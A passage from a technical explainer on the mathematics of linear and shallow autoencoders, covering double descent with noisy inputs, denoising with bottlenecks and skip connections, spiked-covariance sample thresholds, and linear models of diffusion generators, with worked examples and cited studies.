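| Rahimi and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear | −15 dB | 0–20% | no |
| Rahimi and colleagues, synthetic | nonlinear | −15 dB | 90% | yes |
| Rahimi and colleagues, synthetic | linear | −15 dB | 90% | no |
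| Rahimi and colleagues, MNIST | nonlinear, convolutional | −15 dB | 50% | yes |

The two groups' measurements are compatible, because Lupidi and colleagues worked at a noise level where Rahimi and colleagues would not expect a peak either. But the general hypothesis of Lupidi and colleagues was too broad. Peaks also appeared in convolutional networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, with noise at −17 dB, the test error peaked twice.

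Rahimi and colleagues attribute the peaks to how networks of different sizes handle the noise. In the MNIST experiment, a network with 3 channels per layer was too small to fit the noise. One with 5 channels memorised it and gave the worst reconstructions, while one with 60 could fit the noise and still learn the digits. With 70% of the synthetic examples noisy, some intermediate-sized networks had a higher test error after training on 10,000 examples than on 5,000.

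In the synthetic experiments, the peak appeared when the hidden layers were wider than the bottleneck, where extra width has no effect on a linear network. Once every layer was wider than the input, both kinds of network learned the identity and had zero test error.

*Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (2025), which tries to reconcile the findings, describes the debate as ongoing and suggests that input noise plays a critical role. Noise alone is not enough to produce a peak, because the linear network in the −15 dB comparison was trained on the same kind of data and had none. The contamination also doesn't have to be random noise. Rahimi and colleagues found peaks when they replaced some training examples with anomalies, and when the training and test data came from sufficiently different distributions.

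## How does corrupting the input change the result?

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted copy of each example and learns to return the clean original. Copying the input is not a perfect solution, because it copies the corruption too. In a linear denoising autoencoder, if training draws new noise every time it uses an example, the noise acts as a mild penalty that shrinks each principal direction by a known amount. But if each example has only one noisy copy, the test error can become very large when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions.

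### Fresh noise at every step

Suppose the input is x + e, where the entries of the noise e are independent, with mean zero and variance s². The error is then

x − W(x + e) = (I − W)x − We

The two parts are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add. The noise has the same variance in every direction, so the average of ‖We‖² is s²‖W‖². Averaged over the noise, the loss is therefore

L(W1, W2) + s²‖W2W1‖²

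This is the product penalty with α = s². Only the variance of the noise matters, so Gaussian noise and heavier-tailed noise of equal variance give the same result.

As under any product penalty, the best strength for principal direction i is

λ_i/(λ_i + s²)

For the box with s² = 1 and no bottleneck, the three strengths are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The map turns the clean corner (3, 2, 1) into (2.7, 1.6, 0.5), giving a squared error of 0.5. The noise that gets through adds 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 1.7, for a total of 2.2. The identity would reproduce the corner perfectly but let all the noise through, for an error of 3.

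With noisy inputs, a bottleneck still keeps the principal subspace, because keeping direction i lowers the loss by λ_i²/(λ_i + s²), which is larger for directions with more variance. With k = 2, the box's error is 0.9 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.7.

Fresh noise also makes the best map unique when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because any response to a direction without variance now increases the error. For the earlier training set of two corners, with variances 10, 4 and 0, the strengths are 10/11, 4/5 and 0. As s² approaches zero, they approach 1, 1 and 0, which is the minimum-norm solution.

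### Noise compared with weight decay

Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, solved the training equations for fresh noise, using the same kind of aligned start as Saxe and colleagues. With the loss halved and balanced weights, the strength of direction i follows

τ dw_i/dt = 2w_i[λ_i − (λ_i + s²)w_i]

While w_i is small, the noise term is negligible and the strength grows at the rate 2λ_i/τ, as it does without noise. The curve has the same S shape but levels off lower, at λ_i/(λ_i + s²). The solution also covers unbalanced weights. The noise penalty depends only on W, so the imbalance between encoder and decoder stays at its starting value.

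Weight decay, the sum penalty, slows learning from the beginning. With strength α, the equation becomes

τ dw_i/dt = 2w_i(λ_i − α − λ_i w_i)

so the initial growth rate falls to 2(λ_i − α)/τ. The two methods end at the same strength if

α = λ_i s²/(λ_i + s²)

Pretorius and colleagues therefore describe noise as weight decay that adapts to each direction. The matching α is close to s² for high-variance directions. For directions with very little variance, it is just under λ_i, the threshold at which weight decay would remove them.

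When weight decay is set to give direction i the same final strength as noise does, the direction's growth rate is λ_i/(λ_i + s²) times its rate with noise. In the box's example, direction 3 ends at a strength of 0.5 either way. Starting from 0.01, it reaches half that strength at 1.95τ with noise and at 3.89τ with weight decay.

These times assume equal, very small steps. Noise makes the loss surface steeper, so it also requires smaller steps. Pretorius and colleagues report that training with noise is still faster than weight decay when each uses its own best step size. For a single direction, their formulas don't support this. They give the ratio of the best step with noise to the best step with matching weight decay as (2λ + α)/(2λ + 3s²), which simplifies to λ/(λ + s²). Weight decay slows growth by the same factor, so the two methods should be equally fast from a small balanced start.

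Noise keeps its advantage when the directions have very different variances, because the largest variance limits the step size for the whole network. For the box, a uniform weight decay of 0.5 matches the effect of noise on direction 3. This decay allows steps only about 6% larger, but direction 3 takes twice as long to learn.

Training with weight decay also has a second phase that training with noise lacks. Under the sum penalty, the imbalance between the layers decays as e^(−2αt/τ). If the weights start out large and unbalanced, the network first learns the right map and then slowly moves to smaller weights that compute the same map. In the simulations of Pretorius and colleagues, this difference disappeared when the weights started small, because both methods then reached small weights directly.

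Researchers tested the predicted curves on 50,000 MNIST images with 256 hidden units and on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images with 512, setting both the noise variance and the weight decay to 0.5. Over 5,000 epochs, the strengths of directions 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 closely followed the theory, and fewer of them reached their final values under weight decay than with noise. Part of this delay comes from weight decay being the stronger penalty at these settings, where a direction with variance 1 would end at 0.5 with weight decay and at 0.67 with noise. In networks with ReLU units, the researchers adjusted the weight decay until the final strengths roughly agreed. Weight decay still delayed learning and noise did not, though they trained each network only once.

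### One noisy copy of each example

Now suppose each example has one fixed noisy copy, as when the training data are pairs of photographs, one from a poor camera and one from a good one. Let A be the d × n matrix of noise, so the inputs are X + A and the targets are X.

When n is below d, the noise almost certainly makes the n inputs linearly independent, and a linear map can then send them to any outputs at all. A network with k hidden units can only produce outputs of rank k, and the closest such outputs to X are X_k, the matrix that keeps only the k largest singular values of X. Of all the maps that produce them, the one with minimum norm is

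W = X_k(X + A)⁺

where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* obtains this solution by adding a product penalty and letting its strength go to zero. Without a penalty, gradient descent gets close to it only if the encoder starts small, as in a plain autoencoder. The other critical points replace X_k with a different selection of singular components, and all of them are saddles.

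A two-dimensional example shows how badly this can go. The clean points are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the noise has variance 0.25. The training inputs, in order, are (3.5, 0.3), a noisy copy of (3, 0); (−2.5, −0.2), a copy of (−3, 0); and (2.6, 0.6), another copy of (3, 0). The second output is always zero, so only the two weights for the first output matter:

| Training examples | Weights on the two inputs | Average test error |
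|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 and 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 6 and −60 | 1,134 |
| 3 | 0.88 and 1.15 | 0.66 |

With two examples, the network can fit the training data perfectly, but it has to turn 3.5 into 3 and −2.5 into −3. No rescaling of the first coordinate does both. The solution instead exploits the tiny values of the second coordinate, which are pure noise, by giving them a weight of −60. On new data, that weight amplifies the noise enormously. The third example makes a perfect fit impossible, and least squares returns to moderate weights. (A one-unit bottleneck would not help, because the clean data already have rank 1.)

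### Why the peak is near n = d

As in ordinary regression, the pseudoinverse turns very small singular values of the inputs into very large weights. When d and n are large, the smallest nonzero squared singular value of the noise matrix is about

s²(√d − √n)²

With d = 1,000 and s² = 1, this is 250 for n = 250, 2.6 for n = 900, and 1,000 for n = 4,000. It approaches zero as n approaches d. The clean data vary in far fewer directions than the noise, so they change few of the singular values.

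*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) explains the same effect through regularisation. The training loss contains the term ‖WA‖², which penalises large weights in directions where the training noise is large. AAᵀ is ns²I when averaged over fresh noise, so the average penalty is the same in every direction. But a single draw with n close to d leaves some directions with almost no training noise, so the term barely penalises large weights there. The noise in new inputs has its full variance in those directions, and the large weights amplify it. If n is far below d, many directions lie outside the span of the inputs, but the minimum-norm solution gives them zero weight.

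Fresh noise removes the cause of the peak because it is equivalent to repeating the data set indefinitely with a new noise draw for each copy. This makes the effective number of examples much larger than d.

Repeating the data only a few times can make matters worse. Kausik and colleagues repeated the same 1,000 CIFAR images, each with 3,072 numbers, adding new noise to every copy. According to their theory, when the signal is strong, the noise passing through the map contributes

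rs² × d/(d − n) if n is below d, and rs² × n/(n − d) if n is above d

to the test error, where r is the rank of the clean data. The best map for fresh noise contributes only rs². One copy of the 1,000 images multiplies that contribution by about 1.5, three copies by 43 and ten copies by 1.4. Their experiments agreed with the theory that extra copies raise the error when n is below d and lower it when n is above d.

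### The single-layer results

The formulas above come from work on networks without a hidden layer, which train W directly. In *Training Data Size Induced Double Descent for Denoising Feedforward Neural Networks*, Sonthalia and Nadakuditi (2023) derived a formula for the test error on clean data of rank 1 that is exact in the limit of large d and n. They also derived an approximation for higher ranks. The error follows a double descent curve as the number of training examples grows.

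They also found that the best amount of noise in the training inputs makes the ratio of signal to noise lower in training than in testing, and that this gap also follows a double descent curve. But choosing the best noise level does not remove the peak in the test error, as Kausik and colleagues confirmed for data of higher rank. An explicit penalty on W may not remove it either. In *Under-Parameterized Double Descent for Ridge Regularized Least Squares Denoising*, Sonthalia, Li and Gu give an example where the clean data lie on a line and the penalty moves the peak to n above d. As the number of examples varies, the error and the size of W peak at the same point.

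Kausik and colleagues extended the theory to any fixed rank and to test data from a different source. The clean training and test data must lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, but the examples don't have to be independent. The peak occurs for any such test data, because the term that causes it depends only on the weights and the test noise.

To test this, they trained on CIFAR images and tested on CIFAR and two other photograph collections, STL10 and SVHN (house numbers). They projected all the images onto the first 25, 50, 100 or 150 principal directions of the training set and averaged over at least 200 noise draws. The predicted errors were within 1% of the measured ones on average. When they did not project the test images, the predictions had noticeable errors because real images are only approximately low-rank, but still followed the measured curves well.

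### Does a narrower bottleneck help?

Principal component regression avoids the peak by discarding the weakest input directions, but the bottleneck of a denoising autoencoder doesn't discard them. The matrix X_k keeps the main directions of the clean output, but the network still multiplies by the pseudoinverse of all the noisy inputs, including every small singular value. The peak therefore remains even when k is small.

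*Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* gives the test error for networks with a bottleneck when d is at least n + r, where r is the rank of the clean data. The clean data can be any fixed matrix with r far below both n and d, as long as its nonzero singular values are similar in size to each other and to the largest singular value of the noise. The noise is Gaussian, and the clean test data lie in the same subspace as the clean training data.

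On average, the map scales each direction it keeps by

g_i = λ_i/(λ_i + ds²/n)

This is the formula for fresh noise with s² multiplied by d/n, so having fewer examples means more shrinkage. If the training and test data have the same variances, the test error is approximately the sum of two terms:

bias = λ₁(1 − g₁)² + … + λ_k(1 − g_k)² + λ_{k+1} + … + λ_r

variance = s² × d/(d − n) × (g₁ + … + g_k)

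The bias is the error on clean inputs. It falls as the bottleneck widens, because each new unit replaces a missing direction with a shrunken one. The variance is the test noise that remains in the output, and each new unit adds to it. The factor d/(d − n), which causes the peak, appears only in the variance.

For example, place the box in 1,000 dimensions, so that the clean data still have variances 9, 4 and 1 along three directions and don't vary along the others. With noise of variance 1 in every dimension, the formula gives these test errors:

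| Training examples | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.95 | 4.74 | 4.64 |
| 500 | 6.93 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| 800 | 9.52 | 9.56 | 11.09 |
| 900 | 14.01 | 18.02 | 22.04 |
| Fresh noise | 5.90 | 2.70 | 2.20 |

The best width shrinks from three units to one as n gets closer to d. With 900 examples, even the best of these networks does no better than one that always outputs zero, which has an error of 14. With fresh noise, the widest network is always best.

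The CIFAR-10 experiments in the same paper show a similar pattern. Each image had 3,072 numbers, and the data were reduced to rank 100 by keeping only the largest singular values. The number of training images, n, varied, and the test set had 4,500 images. With 50 hidden units, the error peaked when n was close to 3,072. The measured errors agreed closely with the formula, although each came from only one noise draw. Narrower bottlenecks did better in some ranges near the peak, where the variance dominates.

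A network with 50 hidden units can never fit targets of rank 100 exactly, yet it has a peak. The peak depends on the small singular values of the inputs, not on reaching zero training error.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the input directly to the output, so the network computes

(x + e) + W(x + e)

The clean signal now bypasses the bottleneck, and the best W cancels the noise. W is therefore trained to output −A instead of X, and the minimum-norm solution becomes −A_k(X + A)⁺. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, often learn to predict noise in a similar way.

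The skip connection makes the peak much lower. The variance still contains a term with the factor d/(d − n), but the skip connection multiplies that term by roughly k/d. Most of the singular values of X + A come from the noise, so the directions with small singular values, which the pseudoinverse amplifies, overlap little with the large noise components in A_k. This partly cancels the amplification. If there were no signal, −A_kA⁺ would be the negative of a projection and would amplify nothing. The paper proves that the overlap is small in a simplified model, where the clean data have rank 1 and XXᵀ + AAᵀ replaces (X + A)(X + A)ᵀ.

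However, a network with k hidden units can cancel noise in only k directions. The rest goes straight to the output, so the error is always at least about

(d − k)s²

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, with k = 50 and d = 3,072, more than 98% of the noise energy remains. For the box in 1,000 dimensions, the error with a skip connection and three hidden units is about 997, compared with 4.82 without the skip connection at n = 500. The skip connection's smoother error curve helps only if the noise is weak compared with the signal the bottleneck would otherwise lose, or if n is so close to d that the other network's peak error exceeds the error from the remaining noise.

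The floor also explains why the saddles of the network with a skip connection have almost the same test error as its minimum. The paper suggests that this similarity could make diffusion models easier to optimise, but in the linear case it arises mainly because every solution leaves nearly all the noise in place. Putting the skip connection between two inner layers of a four-layer network would avoid the constant floor, but the paper does not calculate the resulting error.

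### Why plain autoencoders have no such peak

The minimum-norm solution for a plain linear autoencoder trained on noisy data is (X + A)_k(X + A)⁺. This is still an orthogonal projection, so it never amplifies noise. In the two-dimensional example, a plain autoencoder trained on the first two noisy points learns the identity. Its error as a denoiser is 0.5, because it leaves the noise unchanged, while the denoising network trained on the same two inputs has an error of 1,134.

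The peak in linear denoising does not contradict Rahimi and colleagues' theorem on widening plain linear autoencoders, because those networks were trained to reproduce any noise in their training data instead of removing it.

The peak also depends on the noise being in the input rather than the target output. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* compares the denoising network with a linear network trained to turn clean images into noisy ones. This network had no peak near n = d because its solution inverts only the nonzero singular values of the clean images, and under the paper's assumptions none of these are close to zero.

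## How many examples are needed to find the right directions?

A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the principal directions of its training sample. Using the network on new data requires the principal directions of the population, the distribution that produced the examples. The two sets of directions differ because the covariance Σ of a finite sample depends partly on chance. We write Σ* for the population covariance, and from here on u_i and λ_i denote its principal directions and eigenvalues.

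Suppose the population is the eight corners of the box, all equally likely, and we draw 100 at random. The squared coordinates are always 9, 4 and 1, so the diagonal of Σ is exact. The products of different coordinates average to zero in the population but not in the sample. For the first two coordinates, each product is 6 or −6, so the average of 100 of them is typically about 0.6 away from zero. This error turns the sample's principal directions away from the coordinate axes.

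### Gaps between eigenvalues

Let E = Σ − Σ* be the sampling error. To a first approximation, the sample's version of u_i leans towards u_j by an angle, in radians, of

u_iᵀEu_j / (λ_i − λ_j)

For the box, directions 1 and 2 typically mix by 0.6/5 = 0.12, or about 7°. Directions 2 and 3 mix by 0.2/3, or about 4°, and directions 1 and 3 by about 2°.

A single direction can tilt towards any of the others, so λ_i must be separated from the eigenvalues directly above and below it. Mixing two kept directions doesn't change the space they span, so the principal subspace is affected only by mixing between kept and discarded directions. The smallest gap between such a pair is λ_k − λ_{k+1}. With k = 2, the learned plane for the box tilts by only about 4°, although the axes within it turn by 7°.

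If the variances were 4, 3.9 and 1, a sample of 100 would give almost no information about the first two axes but would still determine the plane they span well. With variances of 9, 4 and 3.9, even the plane would be unreliable, and reducing the typical lean between directions 2 and 3 to 6° would take about 142,000 examples. But keeping direction 3 instead of direction 2 raises the reconstruction error by only 0.1, so a network can have nearly the best possible error on new data and still have the wrong directions.

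The Davis–Kahan theorem replaces the approximation with a guaranteed bound. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) uses a form in which the sine of the angle between a sample direction and its population counterpart is at most ‖E‖/δ. ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector, and δ is the distance from the sample eigenvalue to the nearest of the other population eigenvalues.

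### The spike threshold

When the dimension d is comparable to the number of examples n, E is no longer small, and sampling error can hide a direction completely. The standard model for studying this is the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed. In its simplest version, the population covariance is

Σ* = I + ℓuuᵀ

Every direction has variance 1, except for u, which has variance 1 + ℓ. (If the background noise has variance v instead, ℓ is the extra variance divided by v.) Let γ = d/n, and let both d and n grow with γ fixed. The squared overlap between u and the first principal direction of the sample, which is the squared cosine of the angle between them, then approaches

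(1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ is above √γ, and 0 otherwise

Below the threshold of n = d/ℓ² examples, the learned direction contains no more information about u than a random direction.

With d = 1,000 and n = 500, γ is 2 and the threshold is √2, about 1.41. A spike with ℓ = 3 is more than twice the threshold, but the learned direction's squared overlap with u is only 0.47, so the two are 47° apart. The table shows results for other sample sizes. It also gives the variance along the learned direction, in the training data and in new data, and the largest variance that pure noise would produce in the training data.

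| Training examples | Squared overlap | Variance in training | Variance in new data | Largest from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 10.7 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

Passing the threshold takes 112 examples, but reaching a squared overlap of 0.9 takes about 4,100. With a stronger spike (ℓ = 30), about 310 examples are enough for the same overlap, which is far fewer than the number of dimensions.

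The last column shows why weak spikes disappear. Even if every direction has a true variance of 1, 500 random points in 1,000 dimensions will have a sample variance of (1 + √γ)² = 5.8 along some direction. The true variance along u is only 4. Training still partly recovers u, because a direction that combines u with some favourable noise has a sample variance of 6.7.

Nadler derives the threshold by choosing axes so that u comes first and the sample covariance of the remaining noise coordinates is diagonal, with entries μ_j. The rest of Σ lies in its first row and column. Its top-left entry is about 1 + ℓ, and the square of the entry that links u to noise direction j averages (1 + ℓ)μ_j/n. An eigenvalue x that is larger than every μ_j then approximately satisfies

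x = (1 + ℓ)[1 + (1/n) Σ_j μ_j/(x − μ_j)]

where the sum runs over the noise directions. As x increases, the right-hand side falls, so the two sides can meet above the noise only if the right-hand side is the larger one at the noise edge, x = (1 + √γ)². At that point the bracket equals 1 + √γ. The condition is therefore (1 + ℓ)(1 + √γ) > (1 + √γ)², which simplifies to ℓ > √γ.

Physicists had earlier obtained these formulas by the replica method, a non-rigorous way of averaging over random data, and called the effect retarded learning. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved the threshold for the largest eigenvalue of complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions. They conjectured that real data have the same threshold. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of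 Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein then proved the eigenvalue formula for any fixed number of spikes, without requiring Gaussian components. Nadler gave a simpler proof that also covers the overlap, and credits Debashis Paul with independently finding a similar approach.

The transition is sharp only in the limit. Nadler found that in a finite data set, the learned direction can still suddenly stop aligning with u as the noise level rises. This happens when the largest eigenvalue due to noise exceeds the one due to the signal, at a noise level that varies between data sets.

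When there are several spikes, each has its own threshold. If the box is again in 1,000 dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in every direction, the values of ℓ are 9, 4 and 1. The first direction becomes detectable at about 12 examples, the second at 63 and the third only at 1,000. With 500 examples, the squared overlaps are 0.80, 0.58 and 0, so a network with three hidden units would use one of them to fit noise.

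### Why training error is too low

The variance along the learned direction is, on average, higher in the training data than in new data, because training selects the direction for its high variance in that sample. For the same reason, reconstruction error tends to be lower on the training data than on new data. The best k-dimensional projection for the population has a training error that, averaged over random samples, equals its true error. Training finds the projection with the lowest error on the sample, so the network's average training error is no higher than that. On new data, no projection of the same rank has a lower average error than the population's best. The lowest achievable error therefore lies between the network's average training error and its average error on new data.

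For 100 random corners of the box and k = 2, the training error averages about 0.975 and the test error about 1.025, compared with an ideal value of 1. In the spike example with 500 examples and one hidden unit, the total variance is 1,003. The ideal network would have an error of 999, but the trained network's error is 996.3 on the training examples and 1,000.6 on new data.

Because of this bias, training error is a poor guide to how many hidden units to use. In the spike example, adding a second unit lowers the training error by almost 5.8 even though there is nothing left to find, but it lowers the error on new data by only about 1. With 500 units, the training error is zero, but the autoencoder still fails to reconstruct about half the variance of new data.

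Widening a plain linear autoencoder never raises its held-out error either, so choosing the width with the lowest held-out error doesn't solve the problem. The size of each reduction is more informative. The first unit lowers the held-out error by 2.4 and each later one by about 1, so the useful units are those added before the reductions level off at the noise variance.

If held-out data are scarce, one can instead count the sample eigenvalues above the noise edge, v(1 + √γ)², where v is the noise variance. This is much stricter than keeping every direction whose sample variance exceeds v. With γ = 2 and v = 1, noise alone produces nonzero eigenvalues from 0.17 to 5.8, so the cutoff is 5.8 rather than 1. Nadler proposes using such results to estimate the number of components, and shows that the edge is higher when the noise variance differs across directions. Real data can have eigenvalues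 clearly above the noise. Baik and colleagues mention 162 recordings of one speech sound, each measured at 256 points, where a few large eigenvalues stand apart from the rest.

A direction can be detectable but not worth keeping. Suppose we train a plain autoencoder with one hidden unit on the noisy spike data and use it to remove noise from new inputs. Let R² be the squared overlap between the learned direction and u. The network's output misses a signal variance of ℓ(1 − R²) and lets through noise of variance 1, so it does better than always returning zero only if ℓR² is above 1. With ℓ = 3 and d = 1,000, this requires more than 333 examples, three times the detection threshold. With 200 examples, the learned direction overlaps with u, but the network has an error of 3.5, compared with 3 for returning zero.

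### Linear models of image generators

At each step of a diffusion model, a denoiser estimates the noise in its input. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) replaces the usual deep network with a separate linear map plus a constant for each step. Because training averages over fresh noise, the best map depends on the training images only through their mean and covariance. The generated samples then follow a Gaussian distribution with the mean of the training set and covariance Σ + cI, where the small constant c comes from regularisation or from using a finite number of steps. The generator therefore generalises to the extent that Σ + cI is close to Σ*.

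When the number of examples n is smaller than the dimension d, at least d − n directions have no variance in the sample, and the model treats everything along them as noise. For example, suppose each input is √0.99 times an image plus √0.01 times unit-variance noise, and the images have a variance of 1 along some direction in the population but 0 in the sample. The training error along this direction is zero, but on new images the model treats the signal as noise. Its squared error in predicting the noise is then 99, compared with 0.99 for the best linear map. Regularisation reduces this error, and so does early stopping, since training learns the directions with little sample variance last.

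Merger and Goldt measured how far the generated distribution is from the true one by the KL divergence. They used synthetic data in 100 dimensions whose variances fell as a power of their rank, as well as the covariances of CelebA, MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For n below d, a steeper fall in the variances gave a smaller divergence, because the missing directions had little variance to begin with. Once n was well above d, the spectrum no longer mattered, and the divergence per dimension was approximately

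d/(4n)

With ten times as many examples as dimensions, for instance, it is 0.025. The spectrum does not affect this value because rescaling a direction changes both distributions in the same way, so a direction with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. Averages over ten random training sets closely followed the theoretical curves, which came from a replica calculation.

This answer looks very different from the spike threshold, where a strong direction needed only a dozen examples, because the error is measured differently. When a denoiser predicts the noise, every missing direction adds a lot to the error, so the change from overfitting to generalising stayed near n = d however steeply the variances fell. If the same denoiser's error is measured on the predicted image instead, a direction with no sample variance adds only its true variance. For steep spectra, this error was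 nearly the same for training sets of quite different sizes.

Merger and Goldt also trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks common in image generation, on growing subsets of the image collections. The test loss again levelled off near n = d, at a lower value than for the linear model. With more images, both kinds of model still kept getting closer to a reference model trained on the largest available set, so the plateau in test loss was a misleading place to stop. To look for memorisation, they compared 400 generated images with their nearest training images. They first removed the five leading principal directions, because even unrelated images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 when both contained large dark or light areas. Copying by the U-Nets faded at around n = d. The linear models produced more varied samples and showed no comparable copying.

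### Why models trained on separate data agree

Two diffusion models trained on separate halves of a data set often turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, traced much of this agreement to the shared mean and covariance of the two halves. They trained U-Nets and transformers on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 face photographs from FFHQ. Given the same noise, networks trained on different sets produced images that were closer to each other than to their nearest training images, so copying training images can't explain the agreement. The linear models for the two sets also gave almost identical outputs, which resembled the deep networks' images.

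When the starting noise is large, a linear diffusion model with a deterministic sampler turns unit-variance noise z into approximately

μ + Σ^{1/2}z

where μ is the mean image. The noise lives in the same space as the images, and Σ^{1/2} is the symmetric square root, which the covariance determines uniquely. There is no equivalent of the arbitrary rotation of hidden units in an autoencoder. The map also doesn't require reliable individual directions. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, mixing their eigenvectors barely changes Σ^{1/2}.

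With limited data, the models share an error too. Wang and colleagues show that, on average over training sets, a linear denoiser for noise of variance s² behaves like the ideal one for a larger variance κ, which solves

κ = s² + (κ/n) Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

where the sum runs over the population eigenvalues. In the spike example with ℓ = 3, d = 1,000 and n = 500, noise of variance 0.1 has the effect of noise of variance 1.18. The denoiser should multiply the component along u by 0.98 and the others by 0.91, but on average it multiplies them by 0.77 and 0.46. (As s² approaches zero, the last figure approaches 0.5, the fraction n/d that survives projection onto the training span.) Generated images therefore vary too little and stay too close to the average image, especially in fine details. Two models can agree partly because both have this bias, so agreement alone does not show that they have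 learned the right distribution.

The theory also predicts where the models differ. For a given input, the variance of the denoiser's output along u_i is proportional to

λ_i/(λ_i + κ)²

which is largest when λ_i equals κ. At high noise levels, two denoisers for faces disagree about the broad shape of the face, and at low levels about small highlights. The expected squared difference between two models is twice this variance. The researchers tested the prediction on linear denoisers trained on 1,000 faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At a noise variance of 1, predicted and measured differences across inputs had a correlation of 0.94. The fit was worse at higher noise levels, probably because the theory ignores errors in the estimated mean.

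Wang and colleagues trained deep networks on images of faces, animals, churches and bedrooms, and on the CIFAR collections, using two separate training sets at each of five sizes from 300 to 30,000. On 64 × 64 pixel faces, networks trained on 1,000 or fewer examples largely reproduced their training images. With 3,000 or more examples, the generated images were no closer to the network's own training set than to the other one. Each of these images has 12,288 numbers, so copying ended well before the number of examples n reached the dimension d, unlike in Merger and Goldt's experiments. Wang and colleagues report that the transition point depends on the network's capacity and the image resolution.

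With 3,000 examples, the generated faces were smooth and close to the average face, as the linear theory predicts, and they varied too little along the middle and lower principal directions. This deficit was gone at about 30,000 examples. For U-Nets trained on that many, the theory's ranking of 1,000 starting noises by how much disagreement they would produce had a correlation of 0.33 with the measured ranking. Any success is notable because the prediction used only the covariance and the number of examples, but most of the variation remains unexplained. The disagreements were also much larger than predicted.

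An experiment that deliberately varied the mean and covariance gives stronger evidence for their role. The researchers sorted 32 × 32 faces by their coordinate along the second principal direction and trained networks on 3,000 images from the top, middle or bottom of the range. From the same starting noise, these networks produced visibly different faces, and the differences were larger than those between networks trained on random subsets. When training ran for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000, the U-Nets' images first became more similar to the linear model's and later less similar. In that later phase, networks trained on separate data also produced images that were less like each other.

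## Which results carry over to nonlinear networks?

Shallow nonlinear autoencoders also learn the principal directions one after another, starting with the largest variance. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt (2022) derived equations for the learning curve of a network with k nonlinear hidden units and a linear output layer. Their data have a few directions of very large variance plus noise in all d dimensions, and each training step uses a new example. The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and they conjecture that it is exact in the limit of large d. A simulation with d = 1,000 and three hidden units closely followed the predicted curve.

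### Shallow networks imitate PCA

The hidden units in that simulation used a sigmoidal (S-shaped) function. The error dropped suddenly between plateaus, and the plateaus matched the errors of PCA with increasing numbers of components. As in linear networks, the steps are clear only if the leading eigenvalues are well separated, and the hidden units end up mixing the principal directions.

As Bourlard and Kamp had argued, a network of this kind can at best match PCA, by keeping its units in their linear range. Gradient descent does find this solution, but slowly. Suppose a hidden unit applies the function erf(h/√2), which is nearly linear around zero, to a Gaussian input h of variance q. With the best decoder weight, the unit fails to reproduce a fraction

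1 − r/arcsin(r), where r = q/(1 + q)

of the variance along its direction. This is 4.5% for q = 1 and 0.14% for q = 0.1. The unit therefore keeps improving as its encoder weights shrink and its decoder weights grow to compensate.

For small q, the lost fraction is about q²/6, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the encoder weight, or to b⁻⁴, where b is the decoder weight. Late in training, most of the change is in b, so gradient flow gives db/dt ∝ b⁻⁵, and b grows as the sixth root of time. Refinetti and Goldt found exponents close to 1/6 in their simulations. A linear network has no such drift, because gradient flow preserves the imbalance between its two layers.

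Tying the weights blocks this route, since the decoder then shrinks along with the encoder. In the experiments, sigmoidal networks with tied weights did hardly better than chance. (In a linear network, tied weights can still reach the PCA error.)

With ReLU units, the biases matter too. Without trained biases, k ReLU units had about the same error as PCA with only k/2 components. One explanation is that a ReLU unit passes on only positive inputs, so reproducing one direction takes two units with opposite weights. When Refinetti and Goldt trained the biases, the biases became large and positive, which kept most inputs in the range where the unit is linear. The biases also added a constant to the output. The network had no output bias to cancel it, so it was left with a small error that PCA doesn't have.

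The equations also worked on real images. Using the covariance measured from 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, they accurately predicted the learning curves of networks with 2, 4 or 6 sigmoidal units throughout training. The images are far from Gaussian, but Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance would have given the same learning curves. ReLU networks behaved the same way.

### Directions that arrive together

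Deeper networks may not keep the same order. Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, trained ReLU autoencoders on the Ising model, a model of magnetism. Each example is a 16 × 16 grid of sites that point up or down, and neighbouring sites tend to point the same way. The study covered 972 training runs, with 1, 4 or 16 hidden layers in each encoder and decoder.

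The squared error per site falls quickly at first. It can then level off near 0.25, the error from always returning the average of the data set, or near 0.1, the error from filling each grid with that grid's own average. Successful networks resolve smaller patches only later. Learning coarse structure before fine structure is roughly what the linear theory predicts, because in data like these the principal directions with more variance correspond to coarser patterns.

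But when Weinmann and Klopotek split the error among the first 13 principal directions, the network did not learn them in order of variance. The error along most of them seemed to fall at about the same time.

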